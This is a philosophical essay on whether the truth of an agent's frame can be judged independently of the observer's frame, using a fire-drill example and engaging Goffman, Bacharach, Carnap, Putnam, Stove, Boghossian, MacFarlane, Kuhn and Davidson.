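# Whether an AI system's frame of a situation can be judged true or false independently of the observer's frame

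## What a frame is, and what judging it independently could mean

An agent acts on a representation of its situation, and that representation can be wrong. But anyone who judges it false relies on a representation of their own. The question is whether that judgment holds for everyone or only for those who already see the situation as the judge does.

Plato attributed to the sophist Protagoras the view that truth is always truth for somebody, and philosophers have since extended the idea to languages, cultures and scientific theories. Frame relativity is the similar thesis that a claim is true or false only relative to a frame, and that no frame is privileged over the rest. Every judge has a frame, but whether frame relativity follows depends on what a frame is and what a judge would have to be independent of.

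### The parts of a frame and their errors

A frame is an agent's representation of a situation. It consists of a vocabulary (the distinctions available in the frame), a situation claim (an account of what is going on), and a relevance ordering (a ranking of the situation's features by how much they matter).

Suppose an office worker hears the fire alarm on a Tuesday. Her employer held drills on the last three Tuesdays, so she assumes this is a fourth. She finishes an email and notices a faint smell in the corridor but gives it no thought. The kitchen two floors below is on fire. Her vocabulary includes "drill" and "fire", her situation claim is "this is a drill", and her relevance ordering puts the email well above the smell.

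The situation claim is the part that can be false, and hers is. (Whether her evidence made it a reasonable thing to believe is a separate matter.)

A vocabulary is neither true nor false, because a list of distinctions is not an assertion, but it can still be ill suited to its user's purpose. Let Ω be the set of ways the morning might be. A vocabulary divides Ω into cells, and the agent cannot describe the difference between two possibilities in the same cell. A situation claim selects one or more cells and is true exactly when the actual morning lies in one of them. Suppose a new colleague sorts mornings only into "alarm" and "no alarm", and correctly claims that there is an alarm. The "alarm" cell contains both mornings on which he can stroll to the car park and mornings on which he should get out fast, so he cannot form the plan "hurry if it is real". His vocabulary is too coarse for his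 purpose because at least one of its cells contains possibilities that call for different actions. Adding distinctions does not always help, because a fine-grained vocabulary can also be ill suited. Someone who sorted alarms by pitch, loudness and day of the week would have dozens of cells, but every one might contain both fires and drills.

A vocabulary can also carry an assumption that is true or false. The office worker assumes that "drill" and "fire" can't both apply. If a real fire broke out during a scheduled drill, both words would apply and her assumption would be false. That assumption belongs with her situation claims, although she would probably never have stated it.

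A relevance ordering goes wrong by being inapt. In a real drill, a worker is right to rank getting to the assembly point in time for the headcount high, because that is most of what matters. The same ranking is a poor one when smoke is filling a stairwell. Here the bad ordering follows from the false situation claim, but an ordering can also be bad when the situation claim is true. A man who knows that the building is burning and goes back for his laptop understands the situation but has the wrong priorities. An observer (whoever judges another agent's frame) needs a standard to call his ordering inapt, and the obvious one is the man's own aim of getting out alive. That makes the verdict relative to an aim but not to the observer, since whether a trip back to the fourth floor serves that aim does not depend on who is judging. If the observer substitutes his own aims, he and the man may disagree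 about what is worth wanting, and inspecting the building will not settle that disagreement.

### Frames in Goffman and Bacharach

The sociologist Erving Goffman did much to popularize the word "frame", and his *Frame Analysis* (1974) centers on the question "What is it that's going on here?" The answer is often not obvious, as Persson (2019) explains in *Framing Social Interaction*, because the same conduct can be serious in one case and play in another. Two people holding hands may be a couple, or one of them may be getting a manicure. Goffman drew on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who had watched monkeys play-fight and concluded that they must be able to signal to each other that a nip is not a bite. A fire drill also imitates something serious, but its bell doesn't signal that it is a drill, because the same bell rings for a real fire.

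Goffman sorted frames by how they arise. The basic ones, which he called primary frameworks, are either natural or social. A natural framework treats an event as purely physical, with no will guiding it, while a social framework treats it as something people do under rules and for reasons. In what Goffman called keying, an activity borrows its pattern from another that already has a meaning, and everyone taking part knows this. A fire drill, for example, is a rehearsal that follows the pattern of a real evacuation. In a fabrication, someone arranges matters so that another person will misunderstand what is happening, as a prankster does by setting off the fire alarm.

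The office worker has misframed the situation by applying the wrong frame, though nobody has tricked her and nobody is rehearsing anything. Murray Davis, whose review opens Davis and Gamson (1975), *Review Symposium*, lists this kind of error as one of three problems that can make a keyed frame fail, along with ambiguity and dispute. In a case of ambiguity, someone is unsure which frame to apply. In the example of a dispute, the police think that a man died of a heart attack and a detective thinks that he was murdered. The example of error is a person who believes he is watching a bank robbery when he is watching the filming of one. The office worker makes the opposite mistake, taking the real thing for a performance. The same distinction arises on computers. Brooks, in *Understanding Virtuality*, proposes using Goffman's concepts to tell virtual worlds from real ones, and in 2026 a group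 of AI agents mistook the real internet for a simulation.

It is less clear how much Goffman himself thought there was to be wrong about. Persson reads the book as aiming partly to show that reality is less solid than people sometimes claim. Yet a category of error requires something to be mistaken about, which for the witness at the bank is the film crew. Davis's review in Davis and Gamson points to a footnote in which Goffman allows that social inquiry can usefully ignore what a physical event might be "in itself", but adds that one must also ask "what the event makes society make of it". Smoke in a stairwell, for example, affects the people on the stairs before any of them has classified it. Davis also complains that Goffman wavers over whether frames organise a person's experience of events or the events themselves. This matters because a frame that partly constitutes an event leaves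 less room for error than a frame inside the agent, which can fail to match the event. Defining a frame as an agent's representation keeps the frame separate from the event, at least to begin with.

The economist Michael Bacharach needed a more exact notion of a frame to explain how people coordinate without communicating. According to *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014), he took a frame to be the set of concepts a player uses when thinking about her situation, and those concepts determine which options she has. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) formally defines a frame as a collection of families of characteristics, such as colour and shape, each of which divides the available objects into cells. For example, a player might face a red cube, a red ball, a blue ball and a yellow ball. If she notices only shape, she can choose the cube but not the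 yellow ball, because she has no way to single it out in thought. The most she can do is pick one of the balls at random. If she also notices colour, she can choose any of the four objects.

A second example from Bacharach and Stahl quantifies the difference. Two players, out of sight of each other, must each point to one of several bottles, and each wins a payoff of 1 if they point to the same one. Suppose there are five bottles, one shaped like a hock bottle and the others like claret bottles. Two players who notice the shapes and both choose the odd one out are certain to match. A player who sees only "bottles" can only pick at random, and will match her partner one time in five whatever the partner does. She believes nothing false, but her vocabulary is measurably worse for this task than one that distinguishes the shapes, which is why "too coarse" deserves to count as a kind of error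 alongside "false".

When Bacharach and Stahl rank possible solutions of a game by payoff, they calculate the payoffs in the "full" frame, which contains every family of characteristics in their model. So the theorists also judge from a frame, though one richer than the players'. They also adopt the principle that a player can assign no probability to another player's having a frame that goes beyond her own, because anyone who suspected her partner of thinking about shapes would already be thinking about shapes herself. Applied to judging, this principle implies that a person can detect coarseness in a poorer frame but not in her own. The office worker can see what is missing from the vocabulary of the colleague who knows only "alarm" and "no alarm", but the colleague cannot. The argument supports only a somewhat weaker principle. A person can suspect that a wine taster notices something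 she does not, without any idea what, but she cannot attribute to the taster a particular distinction that she lacks herself.

Bacharach's frames include some of the relevance ordering as well as the vocabulary. In the version with Stahl, a player's frame contains only the characteristics she is aware of and attends to, not others she could pick out if pressed. By this definition, the smell in the corridor was outside the office worker's frame, even though the worker could have identified burning plastic if asked. Gold quotes a passage from Bacharach's *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006) about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. One player may see "only, or most powerfully" their common interest, and another may focus on her partner's chance to double-cross her. Both features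 are present in the payoffs, and the two players weigh them differently without either having said anything false.

"Frame" has a related meaning in artificial intelligence that helps explain how a frame can come to include a false claim about the situation. In Marvin Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, each frame has slots, or terminals, that are normally already filled with default values. A frame may therefore contain many details that nothing in the situation supports. The office worker's frame for Tuesday alarms included "drill" by default, and she did not infer it from anything she saw or heard that morning.

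### Four senses of "independently"

A fire officer in the car park can see flames behind the kitchen window and judges the worker's situation claim false. Her verdict might be independent of her own frame in any of four senses.

- Frame-free judgement: the observer reaches the verdict without using any frame.
- Judge-invariant truth: the claim under judgement is true or false, and its truth value stays the same whoever does the judging.
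- Shared evidence: there is evidence that holders of both frames can recognise as counting for or against the claim.
- Survival in translation: someone can restate the verdict in the other frame's vocabulary, and it still holds.

The officer in the example cannot judge without a frame, because she could give no verdict if she could not tell smoke from steam or a kitchen from a boiler room. Bacharach and Stahl observe that every player in a game is a "concept-possessor", since otherwise she could not understand her situation at all. The same applies to people who watch. Someone who steps back from one frame still uses another. Persson takes up an example of Goffman's in which a chess player thinks that his opponent's bishop is about to threaten his knight, while a bystander outside the game sees some men who seem to be playing a board game. The bystander has left the frame of chess for the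 frame of pastimes in general. Both descriptions are true, so two frames can differ without conflicting. If independence required frame-free judgement, no verdict on any subject would be independent, and the problem would not be specific to fires or drills.

Judge-invariant truth, by contrast, is still possible. If the kitchen is burning and we replace the officer with the office worker, or with a passer-by who has never heard of drills, the judge's opinion changes but "the kitchen is on fire" remains true. If we keep the officer and all her concepts the same but suppose the fire had never started, the sentence is false. The officer reaches her verdict from within a frame, but whether it is correct depends on the state of the kitchen, not on who is judging.

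This also means the officer has no special authority. Her statement "That is no drill" is itself a situation claim, and if the flames turned out to be a low sun reflected in the glass, she, not the office worker, would be wrong. An observer who claims judge-invariant truth for a verdict opens it to correction by others, including the office worker.

Shared evidence is a further requirement, and judge-invariant truth does not guarantee it. A fire smouldering inside a sealed shaft is a fire before anyone could recognise a sign of it. The problem is harder when the signs are plain but one party's frame explains them away. The worker might attribute the smoke to a smoke machine and take the flames for a realistic effect. Evidence bearing on her claim would then exist, but she would not recognise it as such. Whether the two parties can share evidence depends largely on what their frames have in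 common. According to *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, different frames in the same system share their terminals, which lets them coordinate information gathered from different viewpoints. The worker's and the officer's frames both have a place for heat and for who ordered the alarm, so a call to the building manager would be evidence for both of them.

The verdict survives translation easily between these two, because the worker already has the word "fire" and has only declined to apply it. The colleague who knows only "alarm" and "no alarm" is a harder case, because nobody can put "this is not a drill" into his terms without first teaching him a new distinction. He can still understand some of the verdict's practical content ("leave now, by these stairs"), and the rest is no less true because he can't understand it, just as the hock bottle keeps its shape even if a player hasn't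 noticed shapes. So a verdict can fail to translate and still have a judge-invariant truth value.

### Where a judgement comes from and what makes it true

The argument for frame relativity gets much of its appeal from conflating the frame a judge uses with the conditions under which the judgement is correct. The officer needs the concept of fire to think "the kitchen is on fire", so her thought depends on her frame. We would need a further premise to conclude that the truth of her thought also depends on it.

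Differences in what words mean across frames cannot serve as that premise, because frame relativity in any interesting form requires the same claim to be true relative to one frame and false relative to another. Suppose an insurer uses "fire" only for blazes above a certain size, and the kitchen contains only a burning waste bin. "There is a fire in the kitchen" is then true as the officer uses the words and false as the insurer does. But they have made different claims, and each claim has one truth value. If the officer learned the insurer's rule, she could agree that no fire in his sense had occurred, and he could agree that something was burning.

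Frames are sometimes among the conditions that make a claim true, but this does not help the relativist either. Whether an exercise is a drill depends partly on what its organisers intend, so how they represent the situation helps make "this is a drill" true. The officer in the car park is not an organiser, so her opinion has no effect on whether the exercise is a drill.

Under the formal definition, a situation claim is true when the actual morning lies in the cells it selects, and the definition does not refer to a judge. But someone has to write down Ω, in some vocabulary, before anyone can ask where in it the actual morning falls. A defender of frame relativity can therefore grant that changing the judge does not change the truth value, and still maintain that "the kitchen is burning" describes a fact only within a frame that the officer, the worker and the passer-by all happen to share,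 not a fact outside all frames.

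## The arguments that no frame can be judged from outside

The officer, the office worker and the passer-by share a way of talking about kitchens and fires, and a defender of frame relativity can ask what makes that way of talking correct. Philosophers have offered three main arguments that nothing makes it correct.

### Carnap on choosing a framework

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to reassure scientists who used numbers and properties in their theories but felt uneasy about whether such things exist. He used the term "linguistic framework" for a system of expressions and the rules for using them.

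1. People ask what exists either within a framework, using its rules (an internal question), or about the framework as a whole (an external question).
2. Internal questions have answers, which people find by observation or by logic.
3. To call something real, in the scientific sense, is to give it a place in the system, so nobody can meaningfully call the whole system real or unreal.
4. Accepting a framework means adopting rules for forming and testing statements, which is not the same as asserting anything.
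5. So the choice of a framework is a practical one, and is neither true nor false.

Carnap counted "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" and "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" as internal questions. Someone can answer the first by looking and the second by logic. But he could think of no evidence that a philosopher who says numbers really exist and one who denies it would both accept as relevant, so he concluded that the two were not disagreeing about a fact.

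Whether the kitchen is burning is an internal question in Carnap's sense. The worker and the officer both use what he calls the thing language, the everyday language of observable things and events, and its rules determine which observations count for or against a fire. Carnap classes superstitions and myths as false or dubious internal statements, so he could call "this is a drill" false. Frame relativity requires statements that are true in one framework and false in another, and Carnap doesn't describe any.

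The premise most open to doubt is that accepting a framework asserts nothing. Carnap reports that W. V. Quine saw no sharp boundary between accepting a language and accepting a claim made in it. If the office worker made it a rule of her language that "drill" and "fire" never apply together, a real fire during a drill would give her a factual reason to change the rule. Carnap allows for such reasons. He writes that if people confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that a ball at a séance had moved out of a sealed box, it might seem advisable to describe space with four coordinates instead of three. He would deny only that the ball's movement showed the new framework to be true.

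Scholars disagree about what a Carnapian framework is. Matti Eklund takes it to be just a natural language, such as English. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton 2021) disputes this reading. If Eklund is right, to say that internal questions depend on a framework is to say little more than that people have to ask them in some language.

### Putnam's three individuals

Hilary Putnam drew a stronger conclusion from an exercise in counting.

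1. Imagine a world with exactly three individuals, x1, x2 and x3.
2. Someone who counts in the usual way (Putnam calls him Carnap) finds three objects in it.
3. A "Polish logician", who holds that individuals taken together always have a sum that is also an object, finds seven.
4. The two answers conflict.
5. Nothing in that world makes one way of counting correct and the other incorrect.
6. So there is no fact about how many objects there are apart from a conceptual scheme, a whole system of concepts through which people organise experience.

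The logician counts seven objects: the three individuals, the three pairs (x1 + x2, x1 + x3 and x2 + x3) and the sum of all three. In general, he counts one object for every way of selecting at least one individual, so n individuals give 2ⁿ − 1 objects. He would count 1,023 objects in a world of ten individuals.

Whether the two answers conflict depends on what "object" means. Suppose Carnap uses it only for individuals, and the logician uses it for individuals and their sums. Each can then accept the other's answer. The logician can get Carnap's three by counting only the objects that have no smaller parts, and Carnap can get the logician's seven by counting the ways of selecting one or more individuals. Like the fire officer and the insurer, who used "fire" in two senses, they have made different claims, and both are true whoever assesses them.

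Suppose instead that both men use "object" for everything there is. They now disagree about whether sums exist, and one of them may be wrong. Putnam would answer that words like "object" and "exist" have no single literal sense that could settle the matter. But if so, the two men are again using one word in two ways, and they no longer disagree. So Putnam's argument works only if "object" means the same thing for both men when he says they conflict, and different things when he says neither is mistaken.

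Paul Boghossian raises another objection in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), a book against relativism. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that redescription needs some "basic worldly dough" that exists before anyone describes it. In this example the dough is the three individuals. Putnam could reply that "three individuals" is already Carnap's description, and the reviewer regrets that Boghossian does not discuss the replies Putnam actually gave. But the logician can also say that exactly three things have no parts, so that fact does not belong to Carnap's description alone.

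Disputes like this also occur in real buildings. If a waste bin and a curtain are burning a metre apart, one firefighter may report two fires and another may report one, even if they agree completely about what is burning. Neither would tell the worker to stay at her desk.

### The argument from inescapability

The most popular of the arguments needs no special example.

1. We can judge anything only by using some frame.
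2. So we only ever judge things as our frame presents them.
3. So we never judge how things are.

In *The Frame-Dependent Mind*, an essay from Softmax, a company that builds AI agents, Emmett Shear (2025) argues that we "cannot step outside all frames to find the view from nowhere." The essay also lists the language model Sonnet 3.7 as an author. Shear uses the example of an apple, which a botanist describes as a swollen stem and a physicist as a temporary configuration of atoms, while a cell biologist points out that many of its cells are microbes. He holds that none of these perspectives is fundamentally right or wrong.

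He denies that this makes all frames equal. He thinks a claim can be truer than the alternatives without being true in every frame, and that we should judge a frame by whether it serves the purposes for which someone adopted it. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving objects, which is good enough for catching flies but not for driving a car. Newton's laws are accurate enough for building bridges but not for synchronising GPS satellites.

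The descriptions of the apple are compatible, however. An apple can be a swollen stem, made of atoms and full of microbes all at once. If the apple turned out to be a wax model, the botanist and the cell biologist would both be wrong, and the physicist would have to describe a different arrangement of atoms.

Shear's clearest example comes from physics, where length, duration and simultaneity depend on a frame of reference and no frame is privileged. But a frame of reference is a state of motion from which someone takes measurements, and relativity includes transformations that let one observer work out what another will measure. "The two flashes are simultaneous relative to the platform" is as true for passengers on a moving train as for people on the platform. Shear anticipates an appeal to these transformations and replies that they are contingent, because the conditions for them did not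 exist just after the Big Bang. Even if he is right, the transformations still hold for every observer whenever those conditions exist.

He also cites the No Free Lunch theorem in computer science, according to which an algorithm that performs well on one class of problems must perform poorly on others. An algorithm's usefulness therefore depends on the problem, but two judges considering the same algorithm and problem should still reach the same verdict.

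### Stove's objection

Without supporting examples like these, the argument from inescapability has very little to support it. In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove held a competition to find the worst argument in the world. Half the marks were for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers endorsed it. Stove awarded the prize to himself, as Franklin (2002) recounts in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*. His winning entry was the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only under our conceptual schemes, so we cannot know things as they are in themselves.

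Stove argued that the premise is a truism and the conclusion does not follow from it. In his parody, we can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. Alan Olding's shorter version is "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see."

The argument set out above relies on an ambiguous phrase, "as our frame presents them". The phrase could mean only that we use a frame whenever we judge, which is true but doesn't support the conclusion. The conclusion does follow if the phrase means that the officer is judging a kitchen-as-framed instead of the kitchen, but her use of a frame gives us no reason to believe that she is. Franklin regards hyphenated entities like this one as a reliable sign that someone is using Stove's argument.

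Franklin uses a calculator to explain how a judgement can depend on equipment and still be about the world. The calculator's wiring explains why it displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but the explanation also has to mention that 2 + 2 is 4, because the designers wired the machine to follow arithmetic. In the same way, the officer's eyes and concepts enable her to tell a burning kitchen from a steamy one.

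Stove's objection shows that the argument is invalid, but the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Franklin concedes that there may be a real problem about how we get from experience to the world, since experience depends on what happens inside our heads. He also thinks the classical sceptics had a more serious argument, that nothing in experience distinguishes the true from the false. But a sceptic who doubts whether the officer can know that the kitchen is burning still assumes that it either is or isn't, so scepticism doesn't support frame relativity. Shear goes further than scepticism when he writes that reality itself has no deepest nature to know, but his examples don't establish that.

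### Self-refutation

An older objection to the claim that every truth is relative to a frame goes back to Plato's criticism of Protagoras in the *Theaetetus*. If the claim is true in every frame, it is itself a truth that is not relative. If it is true only in the speaker's frame, people with other frames can agree that it is true for her without changing their own views.

Boghossian agrees that relativism about everything is incoherent, but he doesn't think this argument proves it. He suggests that relativism might be true relative to a theory that everyone would benefit from accepting. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that we can ask whether this suggestion is itself true absolutely or only relatively, which raises the same dilemma again.

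The reviewer is right about that, but the relativist can accept the second option and say without contradiction that her thesis is true relative to her frame. She can then no longer tell others that they are mistaken to reject it. Shear seems to accept this position when he calls his own view of frames a frame. The objection also fails against more limited forms of relativism. "Claims about taste are true only relative to a palate" is not itself a claim about taste, so someone can assert that it is true regardless of palate.

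### Boghossian on facts

Boghossian, whose main target is Richard Rorty, argues that a relativist about facts has to replace "There have been dinosaurs" with "According to a theory that we accept, there have been dinosaurs". One attraction of this change is that it removes inconsistencies. A review of Boghossian's book in The New York Review of Books gives the example of two accounts of how the first Americans arrived, by way of the Bering Strait or out of the earth. The accounts no longer contradict each other once each begins with "according to" and the name of a theory.

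Boghossian then asks whether it is simply a fact that we accept the theory. If it is, some facts are not relative. It would also be strange if there were plain facts about what people believe but none about mountains or giraffes. If it is not, our acceptance of the theory must itself hold according to a theory that we accept, and so must our acceptance of that theory, and so on without end. The claim about dinosaurs then becomes infinitely long, and nobody could state or understand it.

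This argument works well against someone who rewrites claims as Boghossian describes. But a relativist could instead leave "There have been dinosaurs" unchanged and say that its truth is relative. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related complaint, that the traditional dispute with Protagoras was about truth or rational justification, not facts.

### Galileo and Bellarmine

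Boghossian also attacks relativism about justification, the view that evidence supports a belief only relative to a system of principles for weighing evidence. His example is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over the Copernican theory that the earth moves around the sun. Galileo relies on observation, deduction and induction. Bellarmine also relies on revelation, a principle by which the Bible's claim to report the word of God justifies a belief unless something outweighs it. Asked to defend revelation, Bellarmine can only cite the Bible. But Galileo cannot defend induction without using induction either, so it seems that each man can justify his principles only in a circle. (Boghossian repeats the story that Bellarmine refused to look through Galileo's telescope. It is apocryphal, as MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, points out, and Boghossian's own source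 contradicts it.)

Boghossian replies that Bellarmine does not have a rival system. Bellarmine uses his eyes to read the Bible, expects its text to be the same tomorrow, and deduces consequences from it. He also trusts his eyes when he looks at the stars. If revelation were a further basic principle about the heavens, Boghossian argues, Bellarmine's system would be incoherent, because its principles could support opposite conclusions on the same question. So Bellarmine must think that there is ordinary evidence for the Bible's divine origin, and he and Galileo can discuss that evidence by standards they share.

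MacFarlane thinks this argument fails. Principles can conflict without making a system incoherent, because the person using them weighs one against another. Galileo has to weigh observation against induction when induction implies that something he sees is an illusion. Even people who share the same principles may reach different conclusions. Induction licenses a generalisation when someone has observed a pattern "often enough", and how often is enough depends on what that person already believes. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, likewise argue that Boghossian distorts the symmetry between Galileo and Bellarmine.

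Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they started with different beliefs. Suppose Galileo begins by thinking it equally likely that the earth moves and that it doesn't, while Bellarmine puts the odds at 10,000 to 1 against. Both agree that what they see through the telescope is 100 times more probable if the earth moves. By the rules of probability, each should multiply his odds that it moves by 100. Galileo ends up at 100 to 1 in favour and Bellarmine at 100 to 1 against, and neither has made a mistake in updating. MacFarlane points out that a subjective Bayesian, who accepts hardly any constraints on people's initial beliefs, can therefore say that the two men are equally justified, given their starting points.

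So a moderate relativism about justification survives Boghossian's objections. It does not support relativism about truth, because whether the earth moves does not depend on how probable anyone first thought it was. If Galileo and Bellarmine both updated correctly, Bellarmine was justified in believing something false.

### Truth relative to an assessor

MacFarlane also developed much of the best reply to Boghossian's argument about facts. Its basic idea, as Wright (2008) describes it in *Fear of relativism?*, is that for some subjects the same claim can have different truth values in different contexts of assessment. The idea is modelled on David Lewis's treatment of "It is raining", which is true or false only relative to a place, although the sentence does not mention one. The speaker's situation normally supplies the place, whereas on MacFarlane's view the person assessing a claim supplies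 something that its truth depends on.

This avoids the regress because the relativist no longer adds "according to a theory that we accept" to any claim. Wright thinks Boghossian confuses judging by a standard with judging that the standard requires a certain verdict. An atheist can correctly report what Bellarmine's principles require without sharing Bellarmine's judgement. The new view also meets the condition that earlier defences of frame relativity failed to meet, because it allows the same claim to be true for one judge and false for another.

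Its advocates apply it only to certain subjects, though. According to Wright, MacFarlane applies it to these:

- claims about an open future, whose truth depends on when someone assesses them
- conditionals and claims about what might be the case, whose truth depends on the assessor's information
- claims that somebody knows something, whose truth depends on the assessor's standards or on what is at stake for the assessor

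Wright also cites him, along with Peter Lasersohn and Mark Richard, for proposing that the assessor's standards matter in questions of taste, aesthetics, morals and justification.

Suppose the office worker says, "It might be a drill." That is true relative to what she knows at her desk and false relative to what the officer can see from the car park. But "It is a drill" and "The kitchen is on fire" do not belong to any of the subjects on the list, so a relativist who wanted to include them would have to say what the assessor contributes. Wright mentions letting the assessor determine the place for weather reports. On one version, a woman in Cairo could correctly reject a report of rain from Bergen because it was dry in Cairo. We can make sense of such a language, but nobody uses weather reports that way, and there is no more reason to think that we use reports of fires that way.

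The view has difficulties even where its advocates apply it. If a standard of justification is a general claim about what justifies what, then accepting the standard seems to mean believing the claim. A relativist cannot consistently believe that the claim is absolutely true, and Boghossian finds it very hard to see what other attitude she could take. Wright thinks that relativists about morals and justification can escape this problem, but that their view then adds nothing to other, well-established forms of anti-realism (the denial that a subject has objective facts of its own).

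### Can a frame serve its purpose without any truth claim?

Shear proposes asking whether a frame serves its purpose rather than whether it is "The Truth". But "this frame serves its purpose" is also a claim, and anyone applying the test has to decide whether it is true. If the office worker wants to get out of the building alive, her frame serves that purpose only if acting on the frame gets her out.

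Shear could say that this claim also holds only within some frame, and that we should judge that frame by its own purpose. But then he would need another claim about whether the second frame serves its purpose, and another after that. The regress is much like Boghossian's. It ends only when somebody says, as a plain statement of what happened, that the worker got out or that she didn't. Shear makes such statements himself when he says that frogs catch flies and that Newtonian mechanics fails for GPS.

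Carnap holds that we can judge the acceptance of a framework only as more or less expedient, but he adds that how efficient and fruitful it is for a given aim is a factual question and a matter of degree. We can answer that question without a frame-free standpoint. A useful frame doesn't have to be true in every part, since engineers build sound bridges with Newton's laws, which are only approximately correct. How far success is evidence of truth is a separate question.

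### Vocabulary, situation claim and relevance ordering

The arguments from Carnap and Putnam apply to the vocabulary of a frame. Someone does have to choose the distinctions in which to write down Ω, the set of ways the morning might be, and no choice of distinctions is the true one. But choosing which possibilities to distinguish does not determine which of them is actual. Nor does it settle whether the distinctions suit their user's aim. (Thomas Kuhn suggested that rival scientific vocabularies might lack a common measure, and Donald Davidson denied that conceptual schemes could differ so radically.)

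If the argument from inescapability were valid, it would apply to every part of a frame and to the observer's verdict. It is not valid, and it establishes only the truism that every judge uses some vocabulary.

MacFarlane's relativism applies to some claims about a situation, namely those about what might be happening, what will happen and who knows what. If it also holds for moral judgements, it applies to part of the relevance ordering. Whether the man who went back for his laptop cared about the right things might then depend on who is assessing him.

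## Whether two frames can be too different to compare

Putnam's two ways of counting are easy to translate into each other. The case for frame relativity would be stronger if some frames differed so much that nobody could restate the claims of one in the vocabulary of the other. An observer using one frame could not call a claim in the other false, because she could not say what the claim meant. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made a version of this idea famous in 1962, when each argued that some scientific theories are incommensurable.

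### Meanings, standards and observations

"Incommensurable" means "having no common measure", and the term comes from Greek geometry. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. (The diagonal is still plainly the longer of the two.)

Kuhn came to the idea as a graduate student in the 1940s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. Some passages in Aristotle's physics looked like nonsense to him, but he couldn't believe Aristotle had written nonsense. They made sense once he stopped reading "motion" as only change of place. Aristotle's word, *kinesis*, also covers growth, decay and coming into being, so it applies to a growing tree as well as a falling stone.

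Kuhn's original idea had semantic, methodological and perceptual components, as PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, puts it. The change from Aristotle's physics to Newton's illustrates all three:

- Different meanings: "motion" covers many kinds of change for Aristotle and only change of place for Newton.
- Different standards: followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected a theory of mechanics to explain why bodies attract each other. Newton's theory did not, and many people at first rejected it for that reason. Those who accepted it stopped asking the question.
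- Different observations: where a Newtonian sees a pendulum, Kuhn held, an Aristotelian saw a body in constrained fall.

The Newtonian and the Aristotelian observe different things, but they can still agree on a good deal, including where the weight is at any moment and how long it takes to swing back. Similarly, in Kuhn's own example, the theories of Ptolemy and Copernicus classify the heavens differently, but astronomers can directly compare the planetary positions that each theory predicts.

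Standards are harder to reconcile. Kuhn came to think of accuracy, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness as values that scientists weigh differently, so two scientists can reasonably prefer different theories. This resembles the moderate relativism about justification that Boghossian's objections did not refute, and it supports relativism about truth no more than that view does.

Feyerabend argued that "the ball fell down" means one thing to an Aristotelian, for whom the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, and another to a Newtonian, for whom gravity pulled it towards the centre of the earth. If one of them says that the ball fell and the other says that it didn't, they have only made different claims, like the fire officer and the insurer, and have not strictly contradicted each other. But Feyerabend also held that the two theories cannot both be true, because if the newer one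 is right, the basic terms of the older one refer to nothing real. The two sides therefore disagree about what exists, and one of them can be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is a mistake to read Kuhn and Feyerabend as claiming that incommensurable theories cannot be compared, since both men repeatedly denied this. Scholars have often read them that way, however. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, says that for both men the Newtonian and Einsteinian concepts of mass are "too radically different to be compared at all." Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, writes more cautiously of incomparability "or limited comparability".

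Feyerabend even thought that an incommensurable rival could test a theory better than the theory's own predictions could. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Scientists already knew about it, but it counted against classical thermodynamics only after Einstein used the rival kinetic theory to predict its random character and Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction. If Feyerabend was right, people can fail to recognise the errors in their frame until somebody else supplies a different frame.

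### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of radically different conceptual schemes is confused.

1. If two people have different conceptual schemes, they speak languages that they cannot translate into each other. So we can identify a scheme with a language, or with a set of intertranslatable languages.
2. A wholly different scheme would be a language of which we could translate no significant part.
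3. To count as a scheme, it would still have to fit the evidence, and to fit all possible evidence is simply to be true. So it would be largely true but not translatable.
4. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. So we cannot make sense of a wholly different scheme.
5. A partly different scheme would be a language of which we could translate some sentences but not others. We can interpret its speakers only by assuming that they are right about most things, so any difference shows up against a background of shared belief.
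6. Nothing forces us to say that the remaining differences lie in their concepts and not in their opinions.
7. So we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

Davidson replies separately to people who describe schemes as organising the world instead of fitting it. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and someone told to organise only the closet itself would be baffled. Likewise, a language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it. If it sorts the same things as ours, we can use those things to start translating it.

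The fourth step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement of when that sentence is true. For German, one such statement is '"Die Küche brennt" is true if and only if the kitchen is burning.' The second half translates the German sentence into English, so we could not complete the statement for a sentence we could not translate.

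The assumption in the fifth step is the principle of charity. Davidson's example is a man who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in the position of the smaller one. The man may have misjudged the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. In either case, we assume that he has noticed a boat and is talking about it.

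The fire officer has the same choice when the office worker says, "This is a drill." She takes "drill" in its usual sense, rather than as the worker's word for a fire, because somebody who believed the kitchen was burning would probably not stay to finish an email. She therefore judges the claim false. She can identify this one false belief because the worker is right about so much else, including what the bell is for and where the stairs are. Charity thus helps an observer find errors, and Davidson says its purpose is to make meaningful disagreement possible.

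The sixth step seems too strong as a guide to ordinary cases. Davidson says that no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to decide whether a difference lies in beliefs or in concepts. But someone could ask the man on the shore to sketch a yawl, and his sketch would be good evidence of what he means by the word.

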